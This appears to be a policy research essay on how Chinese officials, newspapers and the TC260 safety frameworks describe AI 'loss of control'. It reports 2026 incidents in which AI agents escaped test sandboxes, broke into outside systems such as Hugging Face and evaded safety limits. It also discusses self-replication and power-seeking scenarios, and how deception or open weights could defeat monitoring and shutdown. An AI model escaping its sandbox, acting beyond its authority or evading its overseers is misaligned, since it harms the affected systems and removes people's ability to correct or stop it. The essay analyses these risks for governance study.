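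Xi said two things that those earlier texts had not. He called AI a "trusted tool" of humanity; the Initiative had already called for trustworthy technology, but had not described it as a tool. He also spoke of 失控 (loss of control), saying that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures to prevent it. The verb he used, 完善, usually means improving something that already exists, so he was not announcing a new programme. He did not say what might get out of control or who would lose control. By Cao's account, OpenAI confirmed only in late July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so Xi was probably not reacting to that.

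Responsibility for controlling AI also shifted from developers towards governments, and the means from engineering towards administration, though the wording stayed the same. In 2023, developers were to make their systems easier to explain and predict. In the 2026 speech, Xi addressed governments, and he put "always under human control" at the end of a sentence about laws, monitoring, warnings, emergency response and the prevention of misuse.

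### The People's Daily essays of June and December

*People's Daily* published an essay on AI and security a month before the speech and another four and a half months after it. The June essay, *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026), begins by claiming that AI is reshaping the boundaries of national security and has become a "key variable" in it. It then quotes Xi's 2018 sentence, in which "controllable" comes directly after the people's interests and national security. This opening fits "controllable" in the sense of a technology that the state can regulate better than in the sense of a machine that obeys its engineers. But every official author quotes Xi's sentence, so the opening is only weak evidence of which sense is intended.

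The December essay is much clearer. In *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系*, Zhang Hongshi (2026), head and Party secretary of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, uses 安全可控 about a dozen times and treats AI as controllable chiefly when institutions can regulate it. He wants risks to be preventable, technology controllable, responsibility traceable and regulation effective. Most of the essay covers how to organise this through safety requirements from a model's development to its retirement, stricter checks on high-risk uses, a list of prohibited uses, and a division of duties among government, companies, industry bodies and the public.

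He does include obedience, since the purpose of the whole system is to keep AI 受控于人 (under people's control). He asks for research on detecting abnormal behaviour and wants high-risk systems to have audit trails and 人工兜底 (a human backstop), meaning a person who can take over when the system fails. He also lists 系统失控 (systems out of control) separately from malicious misuse. He doesn't explain how a system might get out of control or what would make it hard to stop, so an engineer would find little in his account to use.

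Control over AI and self-reliance are separate enough concerns that Zhang can write a whole essay on "controllable" AI without mentioning self-reliance or foreign suppliers. He never uses the term 自主可控, and he asks for safety features in computing infrastructure and software frameworks without asking where they were made. Other authors in the same newspaper do emphasize self-reliance. An essay from March 2026, *牢牢掌握人工智能发展和治理主动权*, opens with Xi's instruction to delegates from Jiangsu that China should cooperate abroad in science and technology while staying independent and self-reliant.

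### Whose control?

A sceptic can read "human control" in these texts as control by the state and the Party, and Xinhua's reporting lends itself to that reading. Wei, Zhou and colleagues put Xi's phrase in a subheading and cite the revised Cybersecurity Law, rules on synthetic media and generative AI, and ethical standards as progress towards it, but they don't mention any method for correcting or stopping an AI system. The *Qiushi* commentator's examples of AI risks are bias, narrow information feeds, misuse of data and unequal development. The commentator adds that machines cannot judge what is fair or take responsibility in place of people. This point is about who should decide, and it would hold even for a perfectly obedient machine.

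The security minister's priorities also fit this reading. In a fuller Chinese account of Chen's September essay, the first of his six risks is to political security, which hostile forces threaten with AI-generated rumours. Under the fifth, he worries that AI has outgrown existing methods of governance, so that laws keep falling behind and effective supervision is hard to establish. This is a kind of loss of control by the state.

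This evidence is weaker than it looks. Any government that wanted to keep AI systems obedient would also use laws and standards. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and few people see that as a plan for political control of thought. A list of regulations tells us which tools a government has, but less about what it fears. Xi's wording is also inconclusive. He said 人类, "humanity", and the Party readily names itself when it claims authority over something, as in its rule that "the Party controls the media". But he was speaking to foreign governments at an international conference, where a claim for the Party would have been out of place.

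There is also positive evidence that the phrase carries its ordinary AI safety meaning. The Initiative's demand for explainable and predictable systems makes little sense unless the worry is about what machines do. In the Shanghai speech, Xi listed preventing misuse and, as a separate item, keeping AI under human control. The second item would be redundant if human control only meant stopping people from misusing AI. This is only suggestive, since official prose often repeats itself, but Zhang Hongshi also distinguishes systems out of control from malicious misuse.

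Cao's article of August 2026 is the best evidence. It reports on American models that broke out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems, and it ends with Xi's words about timely measures against 失控 (loss of control), reproduced almost exactly and without attribution. At least one journalist on a central Party newspaper, and presumably his editors, thought that the leader's sentence applied to machines acting beyond their authority. Cao also cites a forecast by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of a 60 per cent chance that AI systems will create their own successors without human help by the end of 2028. Humanity might then lose the 主动权 (initiative) in correcting mistakes. Cao is describing humanity's position against AI with a word that Party authors normally use for China's position against its rivals.

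Even so, this is one newspaper's reading of the sentence in August, after a series of incidents, and it doesn't establish what Xi's drafters meant in July. Cao's main expert, Shao Pengming of Shenzhen Technology University, also brings the discussion back to administration. Shao is less concerned with whether AI has suddenly gone out of control than with whether safety governance has fallen behind what AI can do on its own.

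Some authors hold both views. In the *People's Daily* essay *读懂人工智能的“千里马之喻”*, Gu Yekai (2026) explains Xi's comparison of AI to a 千里马, a horse that can run a thousand *li* in a day. Gu writes that AI has no consciousness of its own and that whether it does good or harm depends on the people who use it, their methods and their aims. On that view, AI cannot escape because it has no mind that could try to. Yet Gu also warns that without reins the horse may become a wild one that humans cannot master, and notes that models are moving from passive training to 自主进化, evolving by themselves. The two claims are compatible, since a system can be hard to stop without being conscious, but Gu does not connect them.

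The two readings give different answers when a user and the state want different things. Suppose a dissident asks a chatbot for a satirical essay about the leadership and the chatbot writes it. An AI safety researcher would say the chatbot is still under human control, because it did what its user asked. For Chen, this is close to the first danger on his list, but he describes that danger as people abusing the technology and never calls it a loss of human control. None of these writers uses "loss of human control" for an obedient machine with a disloyal user, which they would have reason to do if "human" simply meant "Party".

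On balance, "human control" in the leadership's texts has included the ordinary AI safety meaning since 2023, but officials explain it almost entirely in terms of regulation. They assume that the state, as regulator, acts for humanity. Zhang Hongshi gives companies the main responsibility for safety and government departments the job of planning, setting standards and coordinating. He never considers that a government department might itself operate an AI system that people cannot stop.

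## Loss of control in the AI Safety Governance Framework of 2024 and its 2025 revision

According to The Straits Times, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) was the first Chinese AI safety framework to include an explicit scenario of AI escaping human control. TC260 released it on 9 September 2024, the first day of that year's national Cybersecurity Week, and has published a new version at the same event every September since. In July 2024, the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting of its Central Committee, had moved AI safety up the political agenda, but its decision contained few specifics. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) suggested that more clarity might come in September.

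In each version of the Framework, TC260 lists risks, matches them with technical and administrative countermeasures, and adds guidelines for people who develop, deploy and use AI. Companies are not required to follow the Framework, but state media can make it sound more authoritative than it is. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) attributes the second version to "the Chinese government", and an editor's note in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) does the same for the third.

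Still, the regulator supports the framework. Gao Lin, a CAC bureau director, called the first version a "landmark" achievement, according to MLex's *Update to China's AI framework* (2024). Sheehan and Singer found that the second version acknowledges Alibaba, Huawei, and leading laboratories and universities. The text was presumably acceptable to some of the companies that later rules might constrain.

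### Last of twenty-six risks

The 2024 version has 26 risks in two classes. TC260 calls 13 of them "inherent" to the technology, including unexplainable outputs, poisoned training data, backdoors and interrupted chip supplies. The other 13 come from applications of AI and fall into four groups: cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical. Escape from human control is the last of the ethical risks and therefore the last on the whole list. It follows discrimination and the disruption of "traditional social order", which for TC260 includes changing views on employment, fertility and education. (Geopolitechs credits this version with a third class, "derivative" risks, but TC260 added that a year later.)

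An engineer would probably have put escape in the first class. If a model learns in training to pursue something its makers did not intend, the fault exists before anyone applies the model. The break-in at Hugging Face, for instance, began during OpenAI's own tests. TC260 attributes AI risks in general to technical flaws and to misuse, abuse or malicious use. Classing escape as an application risk puts it closer to misuse, although people are not really misusing an AI that competes with them for control.

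The classification also affects the remedies. In a table at the end of the document, TC260 lists only one technical countermeasure for escape, which is that AI systems in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure, should have efficient emergency controls. It lists the same countermeasure for the disruption of social order. This is sensible for an AI system that runs part of a power grid, but it does not cover a system in a developer's laboratory. TC260 lists explainability research and a national AI incident response mechanism under inherent risks, though both would help against a system that people could not understand or stop. The broader measures for all application risks, such as public education and international cooperation, also apply to escape. The most relevant of these is a proposal to register AI systems above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning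 capacity, but TC260 did not set the threshold.

The table is probably a rough guide, and other parts of the document are more useful. TC260 asks developers to test models regularly, including in simulated environments, and to find "effective and reliable alignment algorithms" that keep ethical risks controllable. Alignment means making a model's aims match what people want. Because escape is on the list of ethical risks, this request covers it, at least formally. The clearest demand for human control is in the guidelines for users in key sectors, who should ensure that AI operates under human authorisation and be able to switch quickly to manual methods after an accident. A hospital can do that with a diagnostic tool, but it can do very little about a model that has copied itself to a server abroad.

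The official English text also uses the phrase "loss of control" for much more ordinary failures. Under real-world risks, TC260 warns that improper use or outside attacks may cause AI systems in finance, energy or transport to degrade, stop or go out of control. A search for the phrase would find this passage but miss the one about escape, titled "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future".

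### The passage, clause by clause

The passage on escape is one sentence long. In the official English version, AI's rapid development creates a risk of AI autonomously acquiring external resources, replicating itself, becoming self-aware, seeking external power and "attempting to seize control from humans". The wording in the Reuters report in The Straits Times is somewhat more cautious, with such a future one that "could not be ruled out" and in which AI might compete with humans for control.

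"Cannot be ruled out" is a very weak claim. It gives no date, and it would be true whether the chance was one in three or one in a million. Governments plan for unlikely disasters, but to decide how much to spend on them they need at least a rough idea of the odds, which the passage doesn't give.

Acquiring resources and self-replication are observable behaviours that researchers can test for. Renting a server generates a bill, and an agent that copies its own files to another machine leaves a trace on the network unless it deletes it. The word "autonomously" matters because an agent that rents a server on its user's instructions is only doing its job. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes results from Britain's AI Security Institute for two models that are now old, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o. Both did well on tasks related to obtaining computing power, but had more mixed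 results on the other tasks needed for replication. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has reportedly tested its own models for self-replication but has not published the results.

Self-awareness is a mental state, and nobody has an agreed test for it in a machine. The scenario does not require it, since even a computer virus can spread without inner experience. But the clause on self-awareness comes just before the one on seeking power, which may suggest that a machine must be self-aware before it seeks power. A regulator who took this literally might ignore an agent that was covertly renting servers if nobody thought it was conscious.

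Seeking power and competing for control are harder to classify. People can observe an agent requesting wider permissions or editing the records its supervisors rely on, but they have to infer its purpose to say that it is seeking power. An agent might request the same permissions because it needs them for its assigned task. Investigators can sometimes find evidence of purpose in an agent's messages or written reasoning, as they did after the attack on Hugging Face, but the passage does not indicate what evidence would be enough.

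The sentence also omits most of the causes. It does not explain why an AI would seek resources, how it would obtain the passwords, money or network access it needs, or why the people in charge would fail to notice and switch it off. A common answer to the first question among AI safety researchers is that more resources and fewer interruptions help with almost any goal, so a badly specified goal could be enough.

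The sentence also does not explain how an AI would combine these abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that loss of control would require a system to use several capabilities in sequence, over a long period and in the real world. In February 2026, the report judged this to be beyond current systems. That judgement needs revising after the attack on Hugging Face five months later, although agents that try to find out how their tests are scored are still a long way from competing with humanity for control.

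### What changed in 2025

TC260 and CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, issued version 2.0 on 15 September 2025. The new version kept the list of behaviours but changed much of the surrounding text.

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Class of the escape scenario | Application risks, under ethics | A new third class, "derivative" risks |
| How the scenario begins | Rapid development of AI | A sudden, unexpected "leap" in intelligence |
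| Governance principles | Four, none about loss of control | A fifth: trustworthy application and preventing loss of control |
| Human survival | Not mentioned | The fifth principle covers loss of control that threatens human survival and development |
| Weapons knowledge | AI lowers the skill needed to make and use weapons | "Loss of control" over weapons knowledge, with an explanation of how it happens |
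| Testing | Regular tests by developers | A national assessment system and five grades of risk |
| Monitoring | Providers track risks in real time | Logs during operation and shared risk databases |
| Emergency response | Emergency controls in key sectors; plans and drills | Circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations |

Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, translates the new passage, which begins the scenario with a "leap" in which AI may suddenly become more intelligent than anyone expected. It may then acquire resources, replicate itself and so on. The leap makes the scenario more alarming but fills only one of the gaps, since greater intelligence would make a system better at escaping but wouldn't explain why it would try.

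A sudden leap would also make many of the countermeasures ineffective. Developers test a model before release, and regulators grade its risk, partly by its level of intelligence. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from SESEC, a European office that monitors Chinese standards, lists five risk grades, from "low" to "extremely serious". If a model's abilities jumped after the test, its grade would be out of date. The emergency measures would remain. Sheehan and Singer report that 2.0 suggests circuit breakers and one-click control for extreme situations, and that an appendix on trustworthy AI begins with a system of human control at critical stages, so that people keep the final decision.

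One-click control works only if someone can shut the model down, and Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models. Moonshot, a company in Beijing, released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. In August, according to The Straits Times, the model bypassed a sandbox, an isolated test environment, at Britain's AI Security Institute. Moonshot can shut down its own service, but it cannot recall the copies that other people have downloaded. Version 2.0 was the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of such open models. It calls for stronger assessment of how security flaws spread from them, a countermeasure that Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying.

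The new class of derivative risks makes the placement of the escape scenario even odder. SESEC describes the class as the wider social and environmental effects of using AI on a large scale. Escape is now listed with unemployment, electricity consumption and emotional dependence on chatbots, although a single model could escape from a laboratory without large-scale use of AI. Yet TC260 also made preventing loss of control one of the document's five principles. Most likely, the principle reflects a new priority, while the classification was mostly inherited from 2024, when escape was classed as an ethical problem.

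Framework 2.0's passage on weapons describes a mechanism by which weapons knowledge could pass from training data through retrieval tools to extremists. A company can interrupt that path, for example by removing sensitive material from the training data. The passage on escape describes more frightening stages but offers far fewer places to intervene.

### The experts on the regulator's website

The CAC published expert interpretations of version 2.0 on its website. In one of them, Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, described the revision as a "major leap" in the logic of governance. According to Jiang's summary, Wang argues that the main aim has moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. He wants the Framework to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity.

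In another commentary, Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, reads the fifth principle as a guard against runaway risks to human survival and development. Sheehan and Singer quote him as writing that the revision brought "existential risks" into policy considerations. His two examples are people using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI evolving uncontrollable behaviour, so he also groups misuse with loss of control. Reuters found a similar interpretation on the CAC's website, which also referred to a possible scenario of "AI breaking loose".

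These commentaries are better evidence than the passage itself that somebody meant "loss of control" in the sense familiar from AI safety research. Wang and Hong both wrote about human survival rather than data leaks, and the CAC was willing to publish that interpretation. But the CAC also chose the commentators. Wang's laboratory had already helped to write a voluntary risk framework for advanced AI, published in July 2025, with warning thresholds for loss of control. According to Zhang and colleagues, a model that crosses one of the framework's "red lines" could face limits on further development or release. Wang comes from a part of the Chinese AI field that was already worried about AI escaping control, and an official in charge of content rules might have explained the same document differently.

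### Version 3.0 and self-improving models

The current version dates from 14 September 2026. Xinhua reports that it keeps the basic logic of its predecessors, and it also keeps the principle on preventing loss of control. In the preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating itself, as models learn and optimise on their own and improve recursively. TC260 adds that whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed what people can predict and control "needs attention and vigilance" (literal translation).

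This warning is more useful than the one about a leap. It identifies a process that outsiders can partly measure, the use of AI to build better AI, and the drafters think that process has already begun. It makes no claim about self-awareness. It also shifts the concern from an AI system that might get out of control to a pace of technical progress that might. An off switch on any one model would not slow that progress. Companies and governments would have to slow it, and the preface does not call on them to do so.

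The preface also puts two more immediate dangers first: automated cyberattacks and digital failures that spread into the physical world. The drafters' practical attention has gone mainly to agents. A new appendix on managing the risks of agents takes up nine pages of the Chinese text, compared with two for the appendix on trustworthy AI.

### From guidance to rules

In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. Under the guidelines, as The Straits Times describes them, developers should improve their ability to detect, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, along with data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities.

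Given the items it is listed with, "operational loss of control" probably means that an agent malfunctions or that an attacker hijacks it. This is closer to the "behavioural" sense of 失控 in the 2025 white paper on agents than to a contest between AI and humanity. But the four abilities would be just as useful against an agent that was trying to escape, and engineers can build and test them, unlike a warning about self-awareness. Discovery is the weak point, since the other three depend on it and a deceptive agent would try to prevent it. The user's final say has a similar limit, because a shopper cannot refuse an action that the agent never mentions.

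The guidelines cannot create penalties, because under China's Administrative Penalty Law only laws, regulations and formal government rules can do so. A company that neglected the guidelines could still be penalized if the same conduct broke a binding rule, and few Chinese companies would ignore a request from the CAC. The guidelines therefore have more force than the Framework, but less than Reuters suggests when it writes that they "require" these things.

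The binding duties mostly concern other matters, such as registration and security assessment under the Interim Measures of 2023, incident reporting, and the ordinary security duties of network operators under the amended Cybersecurity Law. That law commits the state, not companies, to monitoring AI risks. None of these rules requires a developer to test whether a model can copy itself or resist being switched off. An unreleased model in a company's own test environment, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, would not need to be registered, because the Interim Measures apply to services for the public.

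Technical standards add detail to the security assessment. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services and took effect in November 2025. It is a recommended standard, so it does not bind companies by itself. Zhang and colleagues count 31 categories of risk in it, covering content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. They conclude that Chinese AI rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, and want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks.

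Emergency planning is further along, though it is unclear what it covers. In September 2025, TC260 issued guidelines on how AI services should respond to security incidents. They define four levels of severity and recommend automatically monitoring a model's inputs and outputs. In February 2025, the government had listed "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases in its national emergency plan. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering AI catastrophes. They may be right, but the same list includes network data security, and an "AI security" incident could be a large data leak or a cyberattack. The entry shows that officials expect AI emergencies, but not that they expect an AI to cause one by escaping human control.

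The trade weekly *网信产业动态周报* reported that in July 2026 the Standardization Administration approved a project for a mandatory national standard on the security of agent applications. Companies have to follow mandatory standards, unlike recommended ones, but approval of the project only starts the drafting. The same issue reported that the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency, promised to speed up work on a general AI law. Neither the standard nor the law is in force.

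### A commitment or a borrowed sentence?

A sceptic could read the 2024 sentence about AI seizing control as an easy way to show foreign readers that China shared their concerns. It came at the end of a long list and had one countermeasure, and its references to self-replication and power-seeking were already common in English-language writing on AI risk. TC260 said the document was meant to build consensus among governments and international organisations, and it published an English translation. MLex led its report on the release with the grading of AI applications and the tracing of AI services, rather than loss of control.

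The passage may owe less to foreign sources than this suggests. In a 2019 white paper, TC260 had already raised the concern that autonomy in AI could lead to algorithmic "self-improvement". Sheehan and Singer argue that 2.0 was written mainly for Chinese readers. TC260 released it at a domestic event, a week before United Nations meetings where China chose to promote a different AI initiative. Chinese agencies have also used the Framework. TC260 drafted a plan of standards four months after the first version, and ten days after the second it invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks.

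The escape scenario has been in the Framework for more than two years, but no binding rule deals with it specifically. Rules requiring labels on AI-generated content, another of the Framework's concerns, are already in force. The Framework puts emotional dependence on human-like chatbots in the same derivative class as escape. Binding measures on such services took effect in July 2026, according to an earlier issue of the trade weekly, ten months after version 2.0 came out. Chatbots are easier to regulate because regulators can inspect a product that millions of people use, whereas nobody yet has a reliable test for whether a model would resist control. But the state could have required companies to run the imperfect tests that already exist and report the results, and so far it has not.

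The sceptical reading fits the 2024 sentence well but the later texts less well, because they add a dedicated principle, emergency switches, a set of abilities for agent developers and a project for a mandatory standard, none of which a borrowed phrase would have required. That standard will be the best test of how far the commitment goes. If it requires only user permissions and activity logs, it will mainly protect people from faulty or hijacked agents. A requirement to test whether an agent evades monitoring or resists shutdown would be the first binding Chinese rule aimed at the danger that TC260 described in 2024.

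## How often Chinese security texts raise loss of control

The three published studies closest to this question do not report how often Chinese security journals discuss AI escaping human control, though a count may exist elsewhere, perhaps in Chinese. One study covers articles on military AI, another academic papers on AI ethics, and the third government and company documents. They suggest that uncontrollable AI is a fairly common subject in Chinese writing on ethics. In official and company documents up to early 2024, it was much less prominent in China than in the United States. Each study measured something slightly different from loss of control, so none can replace a direct count.

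### Military articles, 1988 to 2022

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a content analysis from Lancaster University, is the only one of the three about a security subject. It covers the 140 articles published between 1988 and 2022 in CNKI, China's largest academic database, that had both 智能 ("intelligent") and 军事 ("military") in the title. The articles total more than 800,000 characters, and most of their authors work for Chinese military institutes, universities or companies.

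The paper is about Chinese attention to the United States, so it counts mentions of countries. Ninety of the 140 articles, or 64 per cent, mention the US, which is named more often than all other countries combined. The paper gives no share or rank for autonomy or control risks. The closest it comes is noting that a few authors urge caution. Li Hao and Du Yanbo, for example, warned in 2022 that AI could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the armed forces, but they were worried about hasty military reform, not about losing control of weapons. The articles overwhelmingly urge China to embrace military AI quickly.

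The search was too narrow to show that Chinese military authors ignored loss of control. It would have missed an article called "The risks of autonomous weapons" if the title lacked either of the two words, and such articles are among the most likely to discuss a machine that its operators cannot stop. The sample also ends in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. The researchers' word-counting program could probably count 失控 in the same 140 files in a few minutes.

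### Ethics papers in China and Europe

Nan Jiang's 2025 master's thesis at the University of Helsinki, *Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics*, measured how often papers discuss something close to loss of control, though not in security journals. It compares 844 papers from Chinese institutions with 598 from EU institutions, all from 2015 to 2024. The thesis used the language model GPT-4o-mini to label whether each paper discussed each of 29 topics. A topic's "density" is the share of papers labeled as discussing it.

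Two of the topics relate to loss of control. "Uncontrollability" (不可控性) covers AI behaviour that people cannot predict, understand or control. "Autonomy and agency" covers respect for people's own decisions, the risk of AI acting autonomously, and the roles and rights of AI agents. Autonomy and privacy were leading concerns in both China and Europe. Chinese papers emphasised uncontrollability more than European papers did, and European papers discussed it less after 2019. Nan Jiang charts the topic densities without giving the numbers, so the thesis shows only the rough order of concerns.

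The result for China is plausible, but less solid than the sample of 844 papers suggests. GPT-4o-mini received only the topic names, not their definitions. A paper on whether patients may refuse an AI's diagnosis and a paper on an AI that copies itself could both be counted under "autonomy and agency", so that topic's high rank shows very little about how often the papers discuss AI escaping human control. Nan Jiang also suspects that the question was too loose and that the model counted topics a paper only touched on.

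The thesis corrects for such errors, but crudely. Nan Jiang labelled 78 papers by hand, about ten from each of eight groups defined by region, field and period. For each topic in each group, Nan Jiang then calculated the proportion of the model's answers that were correct, multiplied every answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) by that proportion, and counted the result as a yes if it was at least 0.5.

If the model was right about uncontrollability in eight of the ten papers, every yes in the group becomes 0.8, which still counts as a yes. Every no stays at zero, so the correction changes nothing. If the model was right in only four of the ten, every yes becomes 0.4, which counts as a no. The method can only leave a group's answers unchanged or turn every yes into a no, so it can't correct a moderate error rate.

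The evidence for a European decline is weaker still, because the thesis includes only 23 European papers from before 2020, against 575 from later years. Counting two of those 23 papers differently would change the earlier share by almost nine percentage points.

Chinese authors worried more about uncontrollable AI than European authors did, but they were less likely to propose human oversight as a remedy. They put more weight on legislation, as official Chinese texts do. It would be a mistake to apply these results to security journals, because people who write about ethics have more reason to discuss the relationship between humans and machines than people who write about spies or missiles.

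### Government and company documents

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 30 Chinese documents with 14 American ones. The documents were collected in April 2024, five months before the first version of the Framework. Researchers fluent in both languages read them line by line and extracted 430 passages, 241 of them Chinese. They sorted the passages by type of risk or governance and graded how far the two countries agreed on each.

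Their finding on loss of control is one sentence long. They found "some evidence" of Chinese concern about AI autonomy, self-replication and the evasion of human control, but wrote that these risks were much more widely discussed in the United States. They gave no share or rank for these concerns. The only document they cited for this was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, so readers can't tell which Chinese documents, or how many, contained the evidence.

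The sentence comes from a discussion of "dangerous capabilities", where the researchers rated the two countries' agreement as moderate. That rating also covers weapons, hacking and mass persuasion, and it measures how similarly the two sides understand a risk, not how often they mention it. It is therefore not evidence of moderate Chinese concern about AI escaping control.

The choice of documents probably widened the gap between the countries. The American company documents came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which explicitly call for tests of dangerous capabilities, while the 13 Chinese company documents came from a wider range of firms. Siddiqui and colleagues also left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country tells its own people. That was reasonable, but it excluded the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which China signed and which acknowledged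 that loss of control over AI could do catastrophic harm.

### How to count 失控

A better count would start with a fixed list of texts, such as every article since 2018 with 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") in its title in two Chinese journals of international security. Official speeches, ministers' essays, press briefings and standards would need a separate list. The researcher should draw up both lists before searching for 失控 ("loss of control"), and keep the texts that never mention it, because they are needed to calculate what share of texts use the term.

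The search should cover full texts. Nan Jiang first tried to classify papers from their abstracts, using keyword rules among other methods, but gave up after comparing the results with hand labels. The abstracts often left out topics the papers discussed. Loss of control is probably among the topics abstracts omit most, because many authors mention it only near the end of a list of risks. Researchers should also record which version of each document they counted. Siddiqui and colleagues noticed that TC260 mentioned chemical and biological weapons in a 2024 version of a safety standard and removed the reference in a later draft.

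Searching only for 失控 ("loss of control") would miss some of the most important passages. In the second version of the Framework, as Li Qiang quotes it, the escape scenario contains 脱离人类控制 ("break away from human control") and 争夺控制权 ("contend for the power of control"), but not 失控. A count of documents containing 失控 would still include the Framework, because TC260 used the term elsewhere in it, but a count of passages would omit its clearest description of escape.

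The search therefore needs other terms, such as 脱离控制 ("break away from control"), 不可控 ("uncontrollable"), 自我复制 ("self-replication") and 越狱 ("jailbreak"). Journalists keep adding to the list. For example, *警惕AI“自作主张”！规避使用风险这样做* (China.com.cn, 5 August 2026) uses 自作主张 in its headline to warn of AI acting on its own without asking anybody.

Each added term also brings in irrelevant results. A search for 控制 ("control") in a military journal would return every reference to 指挥控制 ("command and control"). 可控 ("controllable") is even more common in official prose. The July commentary by Wei, Zhou and colleagues on Xi's Shanghai speech contains 失控 ("loss of control") twice and 可控 about seven times, mostly in set phrases about "safe and controllable" AI.

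Searching English translations instead can produce false matches. In September 2026, China Daily ran the headline "Minister calls for AI risk control system" above its report on an essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen's phrase was 风险防治体系, a system for preventing and treating risks. The translator introduced the word "control", which referred to managing risks in general.

Someone has to read each search result to determine what is out of control. The Framework's passage on weapons knowledge, for example, contains 失控 ("loss of control") but is about misuse. *人工智能时代更应绷紧网络安全之弦* (Li Zhengwei, 2026), a commentary in *Guangming Daily*, is a less obvious case. It warns of 极端失控风险, "extreme loss-of-control risk", from agents with extensive permissions that become tools for cyberattacks once somebody "maliciously exploits" them. The agents may exceed their authority, but they do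 so for a human attacker rather than on their own.

Some results are hard to classify. Wei, Zhou and colleagues write that China is preventing AI technology from going out of control and 反噬 human welfare. 反噬 literally means to turn and bite, often of an animal that attacks its owner, so it suggests a machine turning on people. But the risks they list earlier in the article are algorithmic bias, narrow information feeds and misuse of data. An accurate count needs a category for unclear cases, and that category might be large.

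It also matters who raises the concern. In the report by Zhao and colleagues on the July forum in Beijing, only the journalists' introduction mentions the OpenAI models. The roboticist Chen Xiaoping listed four main risks at the forum, none of which was escape: industrial accidents, threats to public safety, harm to people's livelihoods, and society's poor understanding of AI. A researcher who recorded only that the article mentions escape would attribute the journalists' concern to the forum's speakers.

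Republished articles can inflate the total as well. Li Zhengwei's commentary also appeared on a news site in Yantai, a city in Shandong, and official statements about AI often appear on dozens of websites within a day. Counting every copy would measure how widely editors reprinted a text rather than how many different texts raise loss of control.

Finally, two people should sort the results independently and publish how often they agreed. Siddiqui and colleagues settled disagreements by discussion and reported no measure of agreement, and Nan Jiang recommends using more annotators in future. The work is tedious but manageable. Nan Jiang describes an earlier study in which Zhu classified 328 Chinese publications on AI ethics by hand, and most security journals would probably yield fewer relevant articles.

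### Two official lists from September 2026

Two lists of AI risks that Chinese officials published twelve days apart show how much the result depends on the method. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a deputy director of the cybersecurity bureau at the CAC, named five risks at a press conference for the annual Cybersecurity Week. *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), from the state broadcaster's 央视新闻, reports them. On 13 September, Chen Yixin's essay appeared in the CAC's magazine. Gelonghui's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) lists his six risks.

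| | Wang Lihong, CAC, 1 September | Chen Yixin, state security, 13 September |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Technical weaknesses: opaque, unreliable and biased models | Political security: deepfakes and rumours spread by hostile forces |
| 2 | A leap in capabilities: models that find software flaws, and "extreme loss-of-control risk" | Cyberattack and defence |
| 3 | Agents with extensive permissions that attackers can exploit | Espionage and data leaks |
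| 4 | Misuse, ethically risky research and lost jobs | Technological monopoly by other countries |
| 5 | Technological hegemony, including export controls | Social governance: bias, unclear responsibility and outdated laws |
| 6 | | Warfare |

Wang's discussion of the second risk contains 失控 three times. Wang first says that models have become much better at finding software flaws, which makes cyberattacks easier. Wang then describes recent incidents at several technology companies in which agents under test got past their sandboxes, evaded safety limits and attacked real systems outside, and concludes that "extreme loss-of-control risk" calls for great vigilance. Because the agents acted against the instructions of the people running them, 失控 is used here in the sense of escape, or close to it. Wang does not mention self-awareness or a struggle for power, or claim that people were unable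 to stop the agents.

Loss of control is second of the five risks, but the order may not reflect importance. The list starts with flaws inside the models, then covers what models and agents can do, how people misuse them, and international politics, so Wang may have arranged it from the technology outwards. The second item also includes software flaws, which it names before loss of control. The briefing shows that the regulator now treats loss of control as a present concern, but it doesn't show that the regulator considers it the second most serious danger.

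The third risk on Wang's list helps sort results because it describes hijacked agents without the word 失控. Wang warns that attackers could turn such agents into a "springboard" for breaking into networks or a "trojan" for stealing secrets. Two weeks later, in a *Guangming Daily* commentary about the same Cybersecurity Week, Li Zhengwei used both images but ended the sentence with "extreme loss-of-control risk", the phrase Wang had used for models escaping their tests. Li seems to have merged two risks that the regulator had distinguished, an AI that breaks its limits and an AI that a criminal takes over.

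Other writers did not use the word 失控 (loss of control). One was Wei Ping (2026), who praised the third version of the Framework in *AI越“聪明”，网络安全越要“在线”* as a remedy for the security problems of new technology. That version has a principle on preventing loss of control, so endorsing it does not necessarily show interest in that danger.

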